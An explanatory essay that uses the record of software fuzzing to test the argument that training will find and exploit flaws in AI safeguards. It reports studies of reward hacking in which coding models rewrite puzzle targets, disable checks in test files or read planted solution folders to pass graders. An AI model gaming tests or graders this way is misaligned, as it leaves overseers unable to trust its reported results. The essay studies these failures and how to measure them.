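# What software fuzzing shows about whether AI systems will exploit flaws in their safeguards

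## The inference and the three claims inside it

Fuzzing is a way of testing software in which a program called a fuzzer generates large numbers of inputs, runs a target program on them and records those that cause a detectable failure, such as a crash. According to lecture slides from the University of Virginia, this suits security work because the inputs that trigger security flaws are often unrealistic, such as a name of more than 8,000 characters, and a machine can easily produce such inputs. Fuzzers have exposed tens of thousands of flaws.

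Some people take that record as a warning about artificial intelligence. Developers train AI systems by optimization, which tries many behaviours and strengthens those that score well, and they rely on various checks to keep the trained systems within bounds. These people argue that if random inputs find so many flaws in ordinary programs, then optimization, which is far less random, should find the flaws in those checks, and the trained system should exploit them. The conclusion is true for some systems, but the argument combines three claims that need different evidence, and the success of fuzzing supports some of them much more strongly than others.

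### Safeguards and reinforcement learning

A safeguard is anything developers put in place to keep a system's behaviour within intended limits. Some safeguards are ordinary code, such as an input check that rejects over-long names, or a test suite that runs a submitted program on a handful of cases and compares the results with the right answers. A grader, which scores a model's answer, may be a test suite or a second language model. A trained refusal is a learned tendency to decline certain requests, with no code of its own. A safeguard has a flaw if, in at least one case, it accepts or allows something its designers meant it to stop. Such flaws are common. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, cites an audit of two public collections of coding tasks in which the tests for 25% to 28.5% of the audited tasks accepted at least one wrong solution.

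Reinforcement learning trains a system by scoring what it does. A language model assigns probabilities to possible continuations of a prompt, and sampling from them yields a different attempt each time. Researchers call this probability distribution the policy and each sampled attempt a rollout. A grader gives each rollout a number, the reward. The training algorithm then adjusts the model's internal parameters to make high-scoring rollouts more probable and low-scoring ones less so, samples a new batch from the changed policy, and repeats the cycle hundreds or thousands of times.

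The change comes from differences in reward between rollouts for the same problem. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) trained a model with GRPO, a widely used algorithm, and drew eight rollouts for each problem. GRPO weights each rollout by subtracting the group's average reward from its reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. If one rollout passes and earns 1 while the other seven fail and earn 0, the pass gets a weight of about +2.5 and each failure about −0.35. If all eight pass or all eight fail, every weight is zero, so the group doesn't push the model in either direction.

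A rollout that passed by cheating gets the same +2.5 as an honest solution, because the arithmetic doesn't depend on how a rollout earned its reward. The essay *Mitigating Reward Hacking as Institutional Design* (2026) concludes that a model that cheats under such a scheme is doing what its developers trained it to do, because training gave more weight to the cheating attempts and less to the rest. A behaviour that never appears in the sample earns no reward, so training doesn't directly make it more or less likely. Its likelihood may still change along with that of related behaviours, since they all share the same parameters.

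### The argument in steps

Written out, the inference runs as follows.

1. Automated search finds flaws in programs.
2. The safeguards around an AI system are also imperfect artefacts.
3. Training is a search.
4. So a trained system will exploit the flaws in its safeguards.

This version, with fuzzing as its ground, is a reconstruction. Published arguments come close to it from several sides.

The best-known of them compares AI with computer security in general. Nate Soares, then executive director of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), made the comparison in a 2017 talk at Google, *Ensuring Smarter-than-human Intelligence Has a Positive Outcome*. He gave several reasons to expect that alignment, the task of making an AI system's goals match those of its operators, will be difficult. One reason, according to MIRI's published transcript, is that alignment resembles computer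 security in that "systems need to be robust to intelligent searches for loopholes." Soares asks the audience to imagine code with a dozen vulnerabilities, none of them serious in ordinary use. They would never line up by accident, but an intelligent attacker might find all twelve and chain them together.

Soares's worry here is about search, and he says he is not predicting that AI systems will attack their makers. A powerful search over a very large space of options tends to end up at extreme and peculiar points, because a given objective often reaches its maximum there. Designers seldom pictured those points when they wrote their code. He cites an experiment in which Bird and Layzell used a simple genetic algorithm to evolve an oscillating circuit. The algorithm was only hill climbing, with no adversary involved, but its search space was wider than the programmers had imagined. It found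 a circuit that used its own tracks as a radio and replayed an oscillating signal from the test equipment.

Soares's sentence states a requirement for designers, though, while the fuzzing inference makes a prediction. An engineer who cannot tell which loopholes a search will find has good reason to prepare for all of them, but that doesn't mean the search will find them all. Arbital's *AI safety mindset* also mostly concerns what designers should prepare for. It says that an AI system need not be an adversary if its design succeeds, but that strong optimization strains a design much as a clever attacker would. A commenter on the page accepted the advice to assume that an optimizer may optimize very well, but found the step from any impressive use of training to a malicious system much more speculative.

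The security writer Bruce Schneier makes the forecast in his essay *When AIs Start Hacking* (2021). He expects AI to find vulnerabilities in social, economic and political systems and then to exploit them at unprecedented speed and scale. He treats finding and exploiting as two stages of a single process.

Of published work, *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (Ray, 2026) comes closest to the inference. Ray fuzzes the graders that developers use in reinforcement learning and warns that, if a grader is wrong, "optimization can learn the bug." In his experiments, a deliberately buggy mathematics grader accepted 83% of the wrong answers that the fuzzer produced, while a stricter version accepted none of them. A simple search through a fixed pool of answer templates found a wrong answer that the buggy grader would accept within two queries in 94 of 100 trials. This speed is unsurprising, because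 Ray had planted the bugs and built the pool around such mistakes. He also says that his optimization experiments don't estimate how often a neural network would exploit these bugs after training. His evidence therefore covers the first two premises and a small-scale version of the third, but it doesn't settle the conclusion.

It is fair to call training a search. Interconnects' *Using RL's exploitation to debug* proposes training reinforcement-learning agents to search for failures in the simulators that engineers use to test controllers. Such an agent earns reward for causing failures, much as a fuzzer keeps inputs that cause them. Ordinary training instead rewards a high score on a task, so a flaw affects it only if a rollout encounters the flaw and scores higher because of it. Fuzzing produces a list of failing inputs, whereas training produces a policy that will act in new situations,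 and the inference is about what that policy will do.

### Three claims of different form

The existence claim is that a safeguard has at least one flaw. In Ray's notation, A(c) = 1 if the grader accepts an output c, and T(c) = 1 if c is truly correct, so the claim is that some c has A(c) = 1 and T(c) = 0. A single example proves it. Disproving it requires checking every possible output or finding a mathematical proof, so a long search that finds nothing is not enough.

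The discovery claim is a probability, and it has no definite value until someone specifies the search and its budget. Suppose each attempt hits the flaw with probability p, independently of the others. The chance of at least one hit in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. A training run by Lyu and colleagues consisted of 300 steps with 32 problems each and eight rollouts per problem, or 76,800 rollouts. That many rollouts would be practically certain to hit a flaw that one rollout in a thousand hits. For a flaw at one in a million the chance is about 7%, and at one in a billion it is below one in ten thousand. The formula is only a guide, since p changes as training changes the policy. The fuzzing inference is appealing because an unlimited budget would make discovery certain for any p above zero, which makes it easy to go from "a flaw exists" to "the search will find it" even though actual budgets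 are finite.

The exploitation claim is that a trained system will use a flaw it can reach. Supporting it requires measuring how often the system does so under stated conditions, such as the share of tasks on which a particular model with particular instructions takes the shortcut. Researchers can measure this only by giving the finished system access to the flaw and observing what it does, not by inspecting the safeguard or reading training logs.

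### A coding model with an editable test

Suppose a coding model is trained on tasks that each consist of a program to write and a file of tests. The grader runs the test file and gives a reward of 1 if every test passes. By an oversight, the model also has permission to edit the test file, so it could replace the tests with a line that always reports success.

The set-up is realistic. *Maco-RL* (2026), which trained agents by reinforcement learning on a mixture of tasks, found its models copying known fixes from a project's version history. It removed the history that exposed the fixes, and isolated and restored the protected test files so that no edit by an agent could affect the final score. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) deliberately let its model edit the test file. The model had to combine given numbers into a target number by arithmetic. It received the puzzle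 in *solution.py* and the checking code in *test.py*, and could rewrite both. The reward combined the result of the check with a basic score for correct formatting. The researchers separately computed whether the arithmetic was right, and kept that result out of training.

**The file is writable, but no attempt touches it.** Here the existence claim is true, so an auditor who reported the flaw would be right, but the discovery claim is false. Every rollout that earns a reward has solved its task, so training strengthens only honest solutions and the writable file doesn't affect the outcome.

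Khalifa and colleagues report results from a similar case. Of eight models that went straight into reinforcement learning, two learned to cheat and the other six got better at the arithmetic. Those six may have made a few stray edits, so their runs are better evidence that they didn't exploit the flaws than that they didn't discover them. One of the two cheating models, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, ended up cheating on about 60% of problems, always by changing the target number in the puzzle file to one that it could reach. None of the cheating answers that the researchers analysed altered the test file. The model had come to rely on one of the two available flaws, and nobody could have predicted which one from a list of them.

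A search that starts from a different policy can find the same file easily. Khalifa and colleagues also tried training models on worked examples before reinforcement learning, and about 1.2% of those examples happened to contain cheating. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had not learned to cheat without the examples. With them, and with the same safeguard, it cheated on 96% of problems after reinforcement learning, almost always by disabling the check in *test.py*.

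Language models used as graders can be easy to fool and still go unexploited. In the study by Lyu and colleagues, one such grader accepted a lone opening brace as the correct answer on 63% of problems. In a run against this grader, a policy with no special preparation produced only five rollouts out of 76,800 that matched any of 14 known cheating patterns, and no exploitation developed.

**Some training attempts edit the test file, but the finished model doesn't.** In this case, the discovery claim is true and the exploitation claim is false. This can happen if some rollouts overwrite the tests early in training and collect the reward, but the developers notice the edits in their logs and start restoring the original file before scoring. Edits then earn no reward, and the policy gradually stops making them.

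Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) carried out a version of this in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*. They trained a coding model against tests with three known holes, one of which let a program pass by returning an object that counts as equal to anything. When the model was cheating on about 40% of its attempts, they switched the reward to a complete set of tests. The rate fell to 6% within 20 training steps and then to 3%. Yet when the researchers questioned the model about a fixed set of sample cheats, its answers still identified, in roughly 73% of cases, that the program was wrong, that the flawed tests would pass it, and why. When they restored the flawed reward, sustained cheating returned in 22 steps, compared with the 164 it had taken to develop originally.

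A trained model's behavior can also change with its instructions, without further training. In *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, Roth, Bercovich and Efroni (2026) placed a folder containing the reference solution and the tests inside the working environment of 89 programming tasks, and logged every access to those files. Exploiting this flaw meant reading files rather than editing them, but every model had the same access to the folder. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol opened the files in 34.5% of runs with the ordinary task prompt, and in none when the prompt told it not to access solutions or tests. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro opened them in 47.7% of runs with the ordinary prompt, and in 16.3% when the prompt forbade reading that specific folder.

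Roth and colleagues planted the folder after the models' training ended. The models found it while working on their tasks, so a system can exploit a flaw that no rollout in its training touched. Anyone making a discovery claim about the editable test file therefore has to specify whether they mean the search during training, over thousands of sampled attempts, or the finished model's search through the files in front of it.

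## How a fuzzer works and what a crash proves

Fuzzing bears more directly on the existence claim than on the other two. Each failing input that a fuzzer saves may prove that the program has a flaw. How much it proves depends on what the fuzzer counted as a failure and on whether anyone can repeat that failure.

### The basic loop

*An Empirical Study of the Reliability of UNIX Utilities* (Miller, Fredriksen and So, 1989) describes fuzz, the program that gave fuzzing its name. One of the three researchers had logged in to his workstation from home on a stormy night, and noise on the telephone line kept adding stray characters to what he typed. He was surprised that these characters crashed some of the basic programs of UNIX, the operating system he was using. To find out how common such crashes were, the three used scripts that repeated four steps.

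1. Generate an input. Fuzz produced a stream of random characters, up to 100,000 of them, with or without control characters.
2. Run the target. The script fed the stream to one of the system's utilities, such as a text editor or a compiler.
3. Consult the oracle, the rule that decides whether a run counts as a failure. Here a program failed if it crashed, which left a dump of its memory on the disk, or if it hung. Every other run counted as a success, whatever the program had printed.
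4. Save what fails. The script kept the memory dump and the input that had caused it.

The researchers tested 88 utilities across seven versions of UNIX. They tested only one program on one version and between 49 and 85 on each of the other six, where between 24.5% and 33.3% of the programs crashed or hung. The two most popular screen editors were among those that failed. The largest group of failures came from code that ran past the end of a block of memory because it didn't check the length of the input.

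Programmers already knew about this weakness. McVoy (2022) quotes Douglas McIlroy, a veteran of the original UNIX group, recalling that Dennis Ritchie once fed a 2,000-character line to every program in the system's main directory. Many crashed, and nobody was motivated to fix them.

Three decades after the first study, Miller, Zhang and Heymann repeated the experiment in *The Relevance of Classic Fuzz Testing* (2020), again counting a crash or hang as a failure. Nine of 74 utilities failed on Linux (12%), 12 of 76 on MacOS (16%) and 15 of 78 on FreeBSD (19%). These rates were lower than in the first study, but the Linux and MacOS rates were higher than in the group's earlier tests of those systems, which found 9% on Linux in 1995 and 7% on MacOS in 2006. The 2020 tests also used much larger inputs, up to about 100 million characters. Nine of the utilities failed only on inputs above the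 old maximum, so some of the rise may reflect more extensive testing rather than worse code.

### Coverage feedback

Random characters rarely get far into a program that reads a structured file, because the program rejects them at the first check. Most modern fuzzers deal with this by recording which parts of the code each input reaches. Ding and Le Goues describe the procedure in *An Empirical Study of OSS-Fuzz Bugs*. The fuzzer starts with a pool of sample inputs, picks one, changes it slightly, for instance by flipping a bit, and runs the program on the result. If the run fails, the fuzzer reports it. Otherwise, if the new input reached code that no earlier input had reached, the fuzzer adds it to the pool so it can be changed further. The fuzzer repeats this cycle until the time budget runs out.

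Michał Zalewski, who wrote a fuzzer of this kind called afl, demonstrated it in *Pulling JPEGs out of thin air* (2014). He created a text file containing only the word "hello" and had afl run variations of it through djpeg, a program that decodes JPEG images. Djpeg rejected the original file because its first two bytes were wrong. Almost at once, afl tried a version with the correct first byte. Djpeg rejected that too, but took a slightly different path through its code, so afl kept the file and continued changing it. Afl soon found the correct second byte, which completed the JPEG header.

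This works because finding bytes one at a time takes far fewer attempts than guessing them all at once. Guessing two specific bytes together at random takes 65,536 attempts on average. If the first correct byte produces a recognizable signal, the average falls to about 512, or 256 for each byte. A JPEG file needs many more such pieces, and each one multiplies the saving. Afl found them one after another over several hundred million runs, and after about six hours on an eight-core machine it produced its first valid image, a blank gray strip 3 pixels wide and 784 tall.

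The method depends on partial progress being visible. Zalewski describes a program that compares a 14-character password in one step. A guess with 13 correct characters takes the same path as a guess with none, so coverage feedback can't guide the search. His demonstration also didn't expose a flaw, because djpeg is meant to decode valid images. Coverage feedback guides the search, but a fuzzer also needs an oracle, which is a rule for what counts as a failure.

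Oracles have improved too. Developers now often build the target with sanitizers, tools that add checks to a program so that errors such as illegal memory accesses stop it at once. Without these checks, whether an error stops the program can depend on the machine it runs on. In the first UNIX study, some programs tried to read from memory address zero, which is always a mistake. Sun workstations stopped such a program immediately, but on VAX machines it kept running with meaningless data.

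### The industrial record

Google runs OSS-Fuzz, a free service that continuously fuzzes open-source software. After its first five months, the service was processing 10 trillion test inputs a day and had found over 1,000 bugs in 47 projects (Chang, Arya and colleagues, *OSS-Fuzz*, 2017). Böhme and Falk (2020), in *Fuzzing*, cite about 16,000 bugs found in Google's Chrome browser and 11,000 in more than 160 open-source projects. Changelog's *ClusterFuzz* dates those figures to January 2019.

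The open-source total has since grown several times over. According to Google's *OSS-Fuzz* page, by May 2025 developers in 1,000 projects had used the service to find and repair more than 13,000 vulnerabilities and 50,000 bugs. *Does Programming Language Matter?* (Shirai, Nourry and colleagues, 2026) counted 68,495 reports in the OSS-Fuzz issue tracker by mid-June 2025. That number is higher partly because it includes reports that developers hadn't yet resolved or had decided not to fix.

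### Why a crashing input settles the matter

One of the random strings in the first UNIX study, *!o%8f*, crashed the VAX version of csh, a program that reads and carries out typed commands. An exclamation mark makes csh repeat an earlier command, in this case one beginning with "o%8f". There was no such command, so csh put the string into an error message and passed the message to a printing routine. That routine treats a percent sign as the start of a formatting instruction, and "%8f" requires a number, which csh had not supplied. Once the researchers understood the mistake, they wrote a second string by hand, *!o%888888888f*, which made most versions of csh print blank spaces endlessly.

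The random string and the handwritten one are equally good proof that csh had a flaw, because anyone with the right version can type either one and watch the program fail. They don't need to know how many other strings the researchers tried, how likely the search was to hit this one, or whether there was a search at all. One crashing input is enough to prove that a flaw exists, which is why fuzzers preserve it. The original fuzz could repeat a random stream exactly from a stored starting number, and each OSS-Fuzz report comes with a file for triggering the bug.

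Some failures don't repeat, however, and a crash that nobody has repeated suggests a fault but doesn't prove one. Ding and Le Goues examined 23,907 OSS-Fuzz bugs and classed 13% as flaky, meaning that the saved input doesn't reliably trigger them. The share was 30% among timeouts. Developers had left 86% of the flaky bugs unfixed, compared with 12% of the others, and Ding and Le Goues suspect that some were never faults in the software. For example, a program may time out because something it depends on was briefly unavailable. The problem also varies by programming language. Shirai and colleagues found that about 99% of crashes were reproducible in the median Rust project, but only about half were in the median Go project.

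### Limits of the proof

A repeatable crash proves that one program has a flaw according to one oracle, the rule that decides whether a program passes a test. The classic oracle is very lenient. UW-Madison's *Fuzz Testing of Application Reliability* explains that a program doesn't have to respond sensibly to pass and may even quietly exit, so a calculator that printed 5 for 2 + 2 would pass.

The same oracle can also be too strict. In the 2020 study, Miller and colleagues recorded a hang in a Rust version of ptx, an indexing program. Ptx was still processing a single line of 93 million characters, using an algorithm whose running time grows with the square of the line's length. After 34 hours it had processed 22% of the input, and the researchers estimated that the whole run would take 155 hours. The program would have passed with a longer time limit, and the researchers concede that this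 is technically not a hang.

A crash also doesn't have to defeat a safeguard. Of the 23,907 bugs that Ding and Le Goues examined, 52% were of types that mainly make a program unavailable, such as timeouts and running out of memory. Another 14% mainly threatened to leak data from memory, and 2% let an input overwrite memory, which can allow an attacker to run code. In the later study by Shirai and colleagues, the tracker labels about 23% of the bugs as vulnerabilities. In some crashes, a safeguard worked. Ding and Le Goues's bugs include 1,693 assertion violations, in which a check inside the program detected a state that should be impossible and halted the program. The bug is in the code that ran before the check.

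A crash in flex, a tool that generates text scanners, did expose a safeguard that failed to stop what it was supposed to stop. The code included a check that should have stopped the program before a counter dropped below zero. On the system where flex crashed, the build settings had turned that check into an empty statement, so the counter wrapped round to a very large number. The oracle reports this case and the others alike as failures, so telling them apart requires looking at the source code.

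A fuzzing run that finds no failures doesn't prove that a program is free of bugs. In 2024 OSS-Fuzz found a flaw in OpenSSL, a library that encrypts much of the internet's traffic. Google said the flaw had probably been there for two decades (The Hacker News, 2024). OpenSSL already had fuzz targets, the short pieces of code that pass a fuzzer's inputs to a program, but according to Google, the human-written ones couldn't have found the flaw. Google added that a line of code can run during a test and still contain a bug, since it may misbehave only for particular values. FuzzingBrain's *What Changed Since the Last Campaign* lists another OpenSSL flaw, 25 years old, that was found only after a broken fuzzing set-up was repaired.

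Shirai and colleagues consider it improbable that a project could be fuzzed continuously for long and have almost no bugs to find, so they take a record of very few bugs as a likely sign of a bad configuration or a weak fuzz target. Miller and colleagues wrote in their first study that they couldn't estimate how many bugs remained in a given program. How reassuring a run without crashes is depends on how likely the search was to hit a flaw if one existed, which is part of the discovery claim.

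### From many programs to one AI safeguard

A crash in csh proves nothing about a coding model's grader. The argument connecting them is inductive: many programs turned out to have flaws, and the grader resembles those programs, so it probably has flaws too. The strength of this argument depends on how good the sample of programs is and how closely the grader resembles them.

The UNIX studies have the best samples, because they report how many programs passed. At least two-thirds passed on every system in the first study, and more than 80% passed in 2020. Results also depend on the type of target. In *Fuzz Revisited*, Miller, Koski and colleagues (1995) crashed many utilities but none of the network services or graphical display servers they tested. The 2020 study excluded utilities that do only trivial processing, such as the one that copies files.

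It is much harder to find out from the industrial record which programs passed. The home page of afl, *American fuzzy lop*, lists well over a hundred programs in which the fuzzer found notable bugs but does not list those in which it found none. OSS-Fuzz takes projects that are widely used or critical to infrastructure, and their developers have to write the fuzz targets. Shirai and colleagues then dropped every project with fewer than ten bugs, which left 563 of 1,311. Böhme and Falk excluded programs that crashed within the first few minutes because they wanted to measure how discovery slows down. These choices suited each group's purpose, but nobody can work out from such samples what share of all programs have flaws.

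Selective reporting makes flaws look more common than they are. Checking only for crashes and hangs has the opposite effect, because a program that gives wrong answers without crashing or hanging still passes. Nearly all large programs very likely have flaws of some kind.

The resemblance is the weaker part of the argument. Even among ordinary programs, the typical flaw varies by programming language. Shirai and colleagues found that about half the bugs in C and C++ projects came from mismanaged resources, such as memory, while 79% of those in Python projects were failures of control flow, which include failed assertions. The share of bugs that counted as vulnerabilities ranged from under 10% in Rust to 46% in Java. A grader's characteristic flaw, accepting a wrong answer, is another kind again, and a crash detector would miss it because the grader could accept wrong answers for years without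 crashing. Even if a grader did crash on strange input, it might award nothing, which would give a model no reason to produce such input. The comparison is weaker still for a trained refusal, which is learned rather than written as code, so no programmer could have forgotten a check in it.

The fuzzing record is therefore a good reason to examine an AI safeguard, but it can't replace the examination. Direct audits of graders, such as the one Zhang cites, are better evidence about these safeguards than any number of crashes in image decoders.

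### What would count as a crash

Fuzzing a safeguard requires an oracle, a way to tell whether a test has exposed a failure, and AI safeguards seldom have one ready to use. UNIX wrote a memory dump whenever a program crashed, so Miller and colleagues could apply one rule to 88 programs without knowing what each was for. A grader that wrongly accepts an answer leaves no such trace, because it returns a reward of 1, as it does for a correct answer.

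For a grader, the equivalent of a crashing input is a wrong output that the grader accepts. Showing that the output is wrong requires a source of truth outside the grader. This is easy to arrange in arithmetic, as Khalifa and colleagues did for their number puzzles. In programming tasks, the nearest thing is usually a more complete set of tests, but those may also have gaps, and whoever wrote the task ultimately has to say what the program should do. If a language model grades essays, no calculation can settle whether a grade is wrong. People have to judge by a written standard, and they will disagree on borderline essays.

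The editable test file is an intermediate case. A script can compare the file before and after each attempt, which is as easy to do and repeat as looking for a memory dump. But a coding model might edit the file to correct a test that was wrong. The developers decide whether that counts as a failure, since they set the limit that the safeguard is supposed to enforce.

With a trained refusal, the equivalent failure is a reply that provides what the developers meant the model to decline. The developers have to specify which requests are off limits and how much help counts as a failure. A model may refuse at first and then give half the instructions, or it may give complete instructions that don't work. Outside testers can draw these lines differently, but they then prove a flaw by their own standard, much as a tester who stopped waiting for ptx judged that it had hung.

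The same prompt to a language model can produce a refusal on one attempt and compliance on the next. A tester can deal with this by recording the exact model version, prompt and sampling settings, and by reporting how many attempts failed out of, say, a hundred. ClusterFuzz, the system that runs OSS-Fuzz, usually ignores failures it can't reproduce unless they occur very often. That is sensible when a temporary memory shortage may have caused the failure, but it would be a bad rule for testing a refusal that is supposed to hold every time.

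## When a search finds a flaw and when it misses it

Whether a search finds a flaw depends on how often it produces an input that triggers the flaw. A blind fuzzer generates every input at random, without using the results of earlier ones, so how long it is likely to take depends only on p, the probability that one input triggers the flaw. Coverage feedback can raise p during the search, and a different kind of search may have a very different p for the same flaw.

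### Blind search

The chance of at least one hit in n independent inputs is again 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, because all n miss with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The search needs M inputs on average to get its first hit. It always tries at least one, and with probability 1 − p that input misses and the search still needs M more on average. So M = 1 + (1 − p)M, which gives M = 1/p.

A fuzzer that runs 10,000 inputs a second runs 864 million in a day. At that speed, the two formulas give the following results.

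| Chance per input (p) | Average wait | Chance of a hit within a day |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁷ | 17 minutes | almost 100% |
| 10⁻⁸ | 2.8 hours | 99.98% |
| 10⁻⁹ | 28 hours | 58% |
| 10⁻¹⁰ | 12 days | 8% |
| 10⁻¹¹ | 116 days | 0.9% |
| 10⁻¹² | 3.2 years | 0.09% |

The flaw exists in every row of the table, but a one-day search will almost certainly find it in the rows at the top and has almost no chance of finding it in those at the bottom.

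The average wait can mislead because waits vary a great deal. A fuzzer that runs for the average wait has only a 63% chance of hitting the flaw, and about 5% of waits are more than three times the average. Past misses also don't shorten the expected remaining wait. A blind fuzzer that has already spent three years on a flaw with p = 10⁻¹² still has 3.2 years to go on average.

If a program had a flaw with p above about 3.5 × 10⁻⁹, a day of fuzzing would have a more than 95% chance of hitting it. A day without crashes is therefore good evidence against a flaw that common, but little evidence against one a thousand times rarer.

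### What feedback changes

Suppose a program crashes only if its input begins with a particular four-byte password. Each byte has 256 possible values, so random guessing takes 256⁴, or about 4.3 billion, attempts on average. At 10,000 attempts a second, that is about five days. Now suppose the program signals each correct byte and the fuzzer can work on the bytes separately. It then needs about 256 guesses per byte, or 1,024 in total, which takes about a tenth of a second. The feedback reduces the number of guesses by a factor of about four million, and the same effect let afl assemble a JPEG header.

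A real fuzzer is a little slower because it doesn't know which byte to change. If it picks one of the four positions at random for each guess, and the program checks the bytes from left to right, finding each byte takes 1,024 guesses on average. The whole password takes about 4,096, which is still less than half a second of guessing.

The saving disappears if the program compares all four bytes in one step, as with Zalewski's 14-character password. It also disappears if the program scrambles the input before checking it, so that changing any byte of the input changes every byte of the result. The fuzzer may then detect that part of the result is right, but it can't keep that part while it searches for the rest.

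Whether a fuzzer finds a flaw also depends on its starting files. If one of them already contains the password, the fuzzer doesn't have to guess it. In slides from 2016, the security researcher j00ru recommended collecting sample files because some contain structures that are difficult or impossible for a fuzzer to build from coverage feedback alone, such as the trees that compressed formats use for decoding.

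So how hard a flaw is to find depends on the search. The same four bytes can take five days or a fraction of a second to find, depending on how the programmer wrote the comparison and what the fuzzer started with.

### Why each new bug costs more than the last

Böhme and Falk measured how the number of bugs found grows with computing power. They ran LibFuzzer, a coverage-guided fuzzer from Google, on 263 programs from OSS-Fuzz and on 25 others that each contained a known vulnerability. Each run lasted six hours, and they repeated the runs four times for the first group and 20 times for the second. They also ran another fuzzer, afl, on six larger programs, mostly for 96 hours at a time. In total, they used more than four years of processor time.

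Böhme and Falk found that twice as many machines can rediscover the same known bugs in half the time. At that rate, 512 machines would expose in under a minute the vulnerabilities that one machine took 5 hours and 40 minutes to expose. But each additional bug found in the same amount of time requires multiplying the number of machines. In their example, one more bug might require twice as many.

They estimated the results for 512 machines by recording when each discovery happened on a single processor core and dividing those times by 512. This assumes that the machines would share everything they found without any overhead, so the first result follows almost directly from the assumption. The second comes from the measurements, in which the fuzzers found roughly the same number of new bugs each time the running time doubled. Real machines would do worse than calculated because sharing adds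 overhead. In a preliminary test, 32 coverage-guided fuzzers that didn't share their saved inputs scaled little better than 32 blind ones.

Each new bug takes many more machines to find because p varies so widely between flaws. Suppose a program has six flaws, one for each row of the table above. A day of blind fuzzing will find the top two and perhaps the third. With ten times as many machines, every flaw takes a tenth of the time to find. This moves each flaw up a row, so a day's search finds roughly one more. Finding another takes ten times as many machines again. The extra machines also find the easy flaws at the top ten times sooner, but that doesn't add to the total.

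Böhme and Falk tested this explanation in a simulation where each bug's chance of being found by one machine ranged from certainty down to about one in four billion, spread evenly on a logarithmic scale. With 1,000 bugs, each doubling of the number of machines added about the same number of discoveries. With a single bug, the chance of finding it stayed close to zero until the number of inputs approached 1/p, where p is the chance that one input finds the bug, and then rose quickly towards one.

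The known vulnerabilities in the 25 test programs varied just as much in how easy they were to find. LibFuzzer found the one in c-ares, a networking library, within 20 seconds in all 20 runs. It never found the ones in harfbuzz, which arranges text, or lcms, which manages colors.

The pattern depends on this spread, so it may not always hold. If every remaining bug were equally rare, a large enough increase in machines would find most of them at about the same time. Progress can also be slower than the pattern predicts. In Wireshark, a program for inspecting network traffic, the equivalent of 64 machines covered no more of the code in 45 minutes than the equivalent of eight. In libxml2, which reads structured documents, progress unexpectedly sped up partway through. Böhme and Falk extended those runs to three months and found two phases, each with its own steady rate.

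They illustrate how much computing power it takes to find new bugs with a hypothetical case. Suppose Google has fuzzed its software on 25,000 machines for a month and no longer finds anything new. It switches to 2.5 million machines for another month, finds five critical bugs and fixes them. An attacker who then runs the same fuzzer for a month on 250 million machines, 100 times as many as Google used, should find at most five more. These numbers are projected from the pattern, not measured, but they suggest that an attacker's advantage in computing power helps much less than its size implies.

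The example assumes the attacker uses the same fuzzer. One practitioner whose comments Böhme and Falk reprint points out that better feedback or better ways of altering inputs can cut the computation needed to find a bug by orders of magnitude. In the table, a better fuzzer can move a flaw up several rows without any extra machines. Böhme and Falk agree that once a fuzzer stops finding bugs, developers should improve it instead of simply adding machines.

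The pattern also helps explain why fuzzing seems so effective at first. In a program that nobody has fuzzed before, most of the vulnerabilities that fuzzing can find turn up with relatively little effort. Extrapolating from that early rate therefore greatly overestimates how many more the search will find.

### Estimating what a search has left to find

As a fuzzer's discoveries slow down, developers have to decide when to stop it. Liyanage, Lee and colleagues, in *Extrapolating Coverage Rate in Greybox Fuzzing*, mention the simple rule of stopping when the fuzzer covers fewer than, say, ten new branches of the code in 15 minutes. The residual risk, which is the probability that the next input reveals an undiscovered bug, is more informative, but nobody can calculate it directly without knowing which inputs trigger the unknown bugs.

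*STADS* (Böhme, 2018) applies a method from ecology to fuzzing. Biologists who collect insects in a rainforest can estimate how likely the next insect is to belong to a species they haven't seen, using only the insects they have already caught. In fuzzing, each input corresponds to an insect, and the path it takes through the program can be treated as its species. The Good-Turing estimate of the chance that the next input takes a new path is f₁/n, where n is the number of inputs so far and f₁ is the number of paths that exactly one of them took.

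This works because the next input is in almost the same position as an input removed at random from the sample, since both come from the same source. The removed input's path would be new to the remaining inputs only if none of them took it, which is true for exactly f₁/n of the inputs in the sample.

Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed the estimate during the Second World War, while working on the German navy's Enigma cipher. Operators chose three-letter groups from a book as part of the key, and Turing wanted to know how likely the next message was to use a group that the codebreakers had already seen. The Fuzzing Book's *When To Stop Fuzzing* simulates a simplified version of this problem. After 2,000 messages, 802 groups had appeared exactly once, so the estimated chance of a new group was 802/2,000, or 40.1%. Of 1,000 further messages, 41.2% used a group that hadn't appeared in the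 first 2,000.

Böhme applied the method to a week of fuzzing libjpeg-turbo, an image library, in which the fuzzer afl found no crashes. After 12 hours, afl had run 63.6 million inputs and 447 paths had occurred once, so the estimate was about 7 in a million. After 24 hours, it had run 124.8 million inputs and 95 paths had occurred once, so the estimate fell to about 0.8 in a million.

These estimates are for the chance of finding a new path, and most new paths don't contain a bug. But if the classification puts crashing inputs in classes of their own, any input that reveals the first bug must belong to a new class. The chance of finding a new class is therefore an upper limit on the residual risk.

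It is easy to read too much into the estimate, because it is a chance per input and fuzzers run a great many inputs. Even after the first day of Böhme's afl run, the expected rate was about one new path every 15 minutes. The estimate also covers only inputs that the fuzzer used can generate from its starting files and its ways of changing them, as Böhme notes in a footnote. It doesn't limit what someone could find by producing inputs another way.

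Good-Turing assumes that every input comes from the same source. A coverage-guided fuzzer violates this assumption whenever it saves an input to modify later. In the password example, a random guess at all four bytes succeeds once in 4.3 billion attempts. Once the fuzzer has saved a file with three correct bytes, a random change to the last byte succeeds once in 256. The flaw is the same, but p, the chance that an input triggers it, has risen by a factor of more than 16 million, and the earlier inputs in the sample no longer represent what the fuzzer generates.

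In *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021) found that estimates designed for blind fuzzing substantially understate the remaining risk when the fuzzer learns from earlier inputs. They call this adaptive bias. An engineer who stops fuzzing when such an estimate falls to the level of risk she accepts might need to continue for orders of magnitude longer before the real risk is that low.

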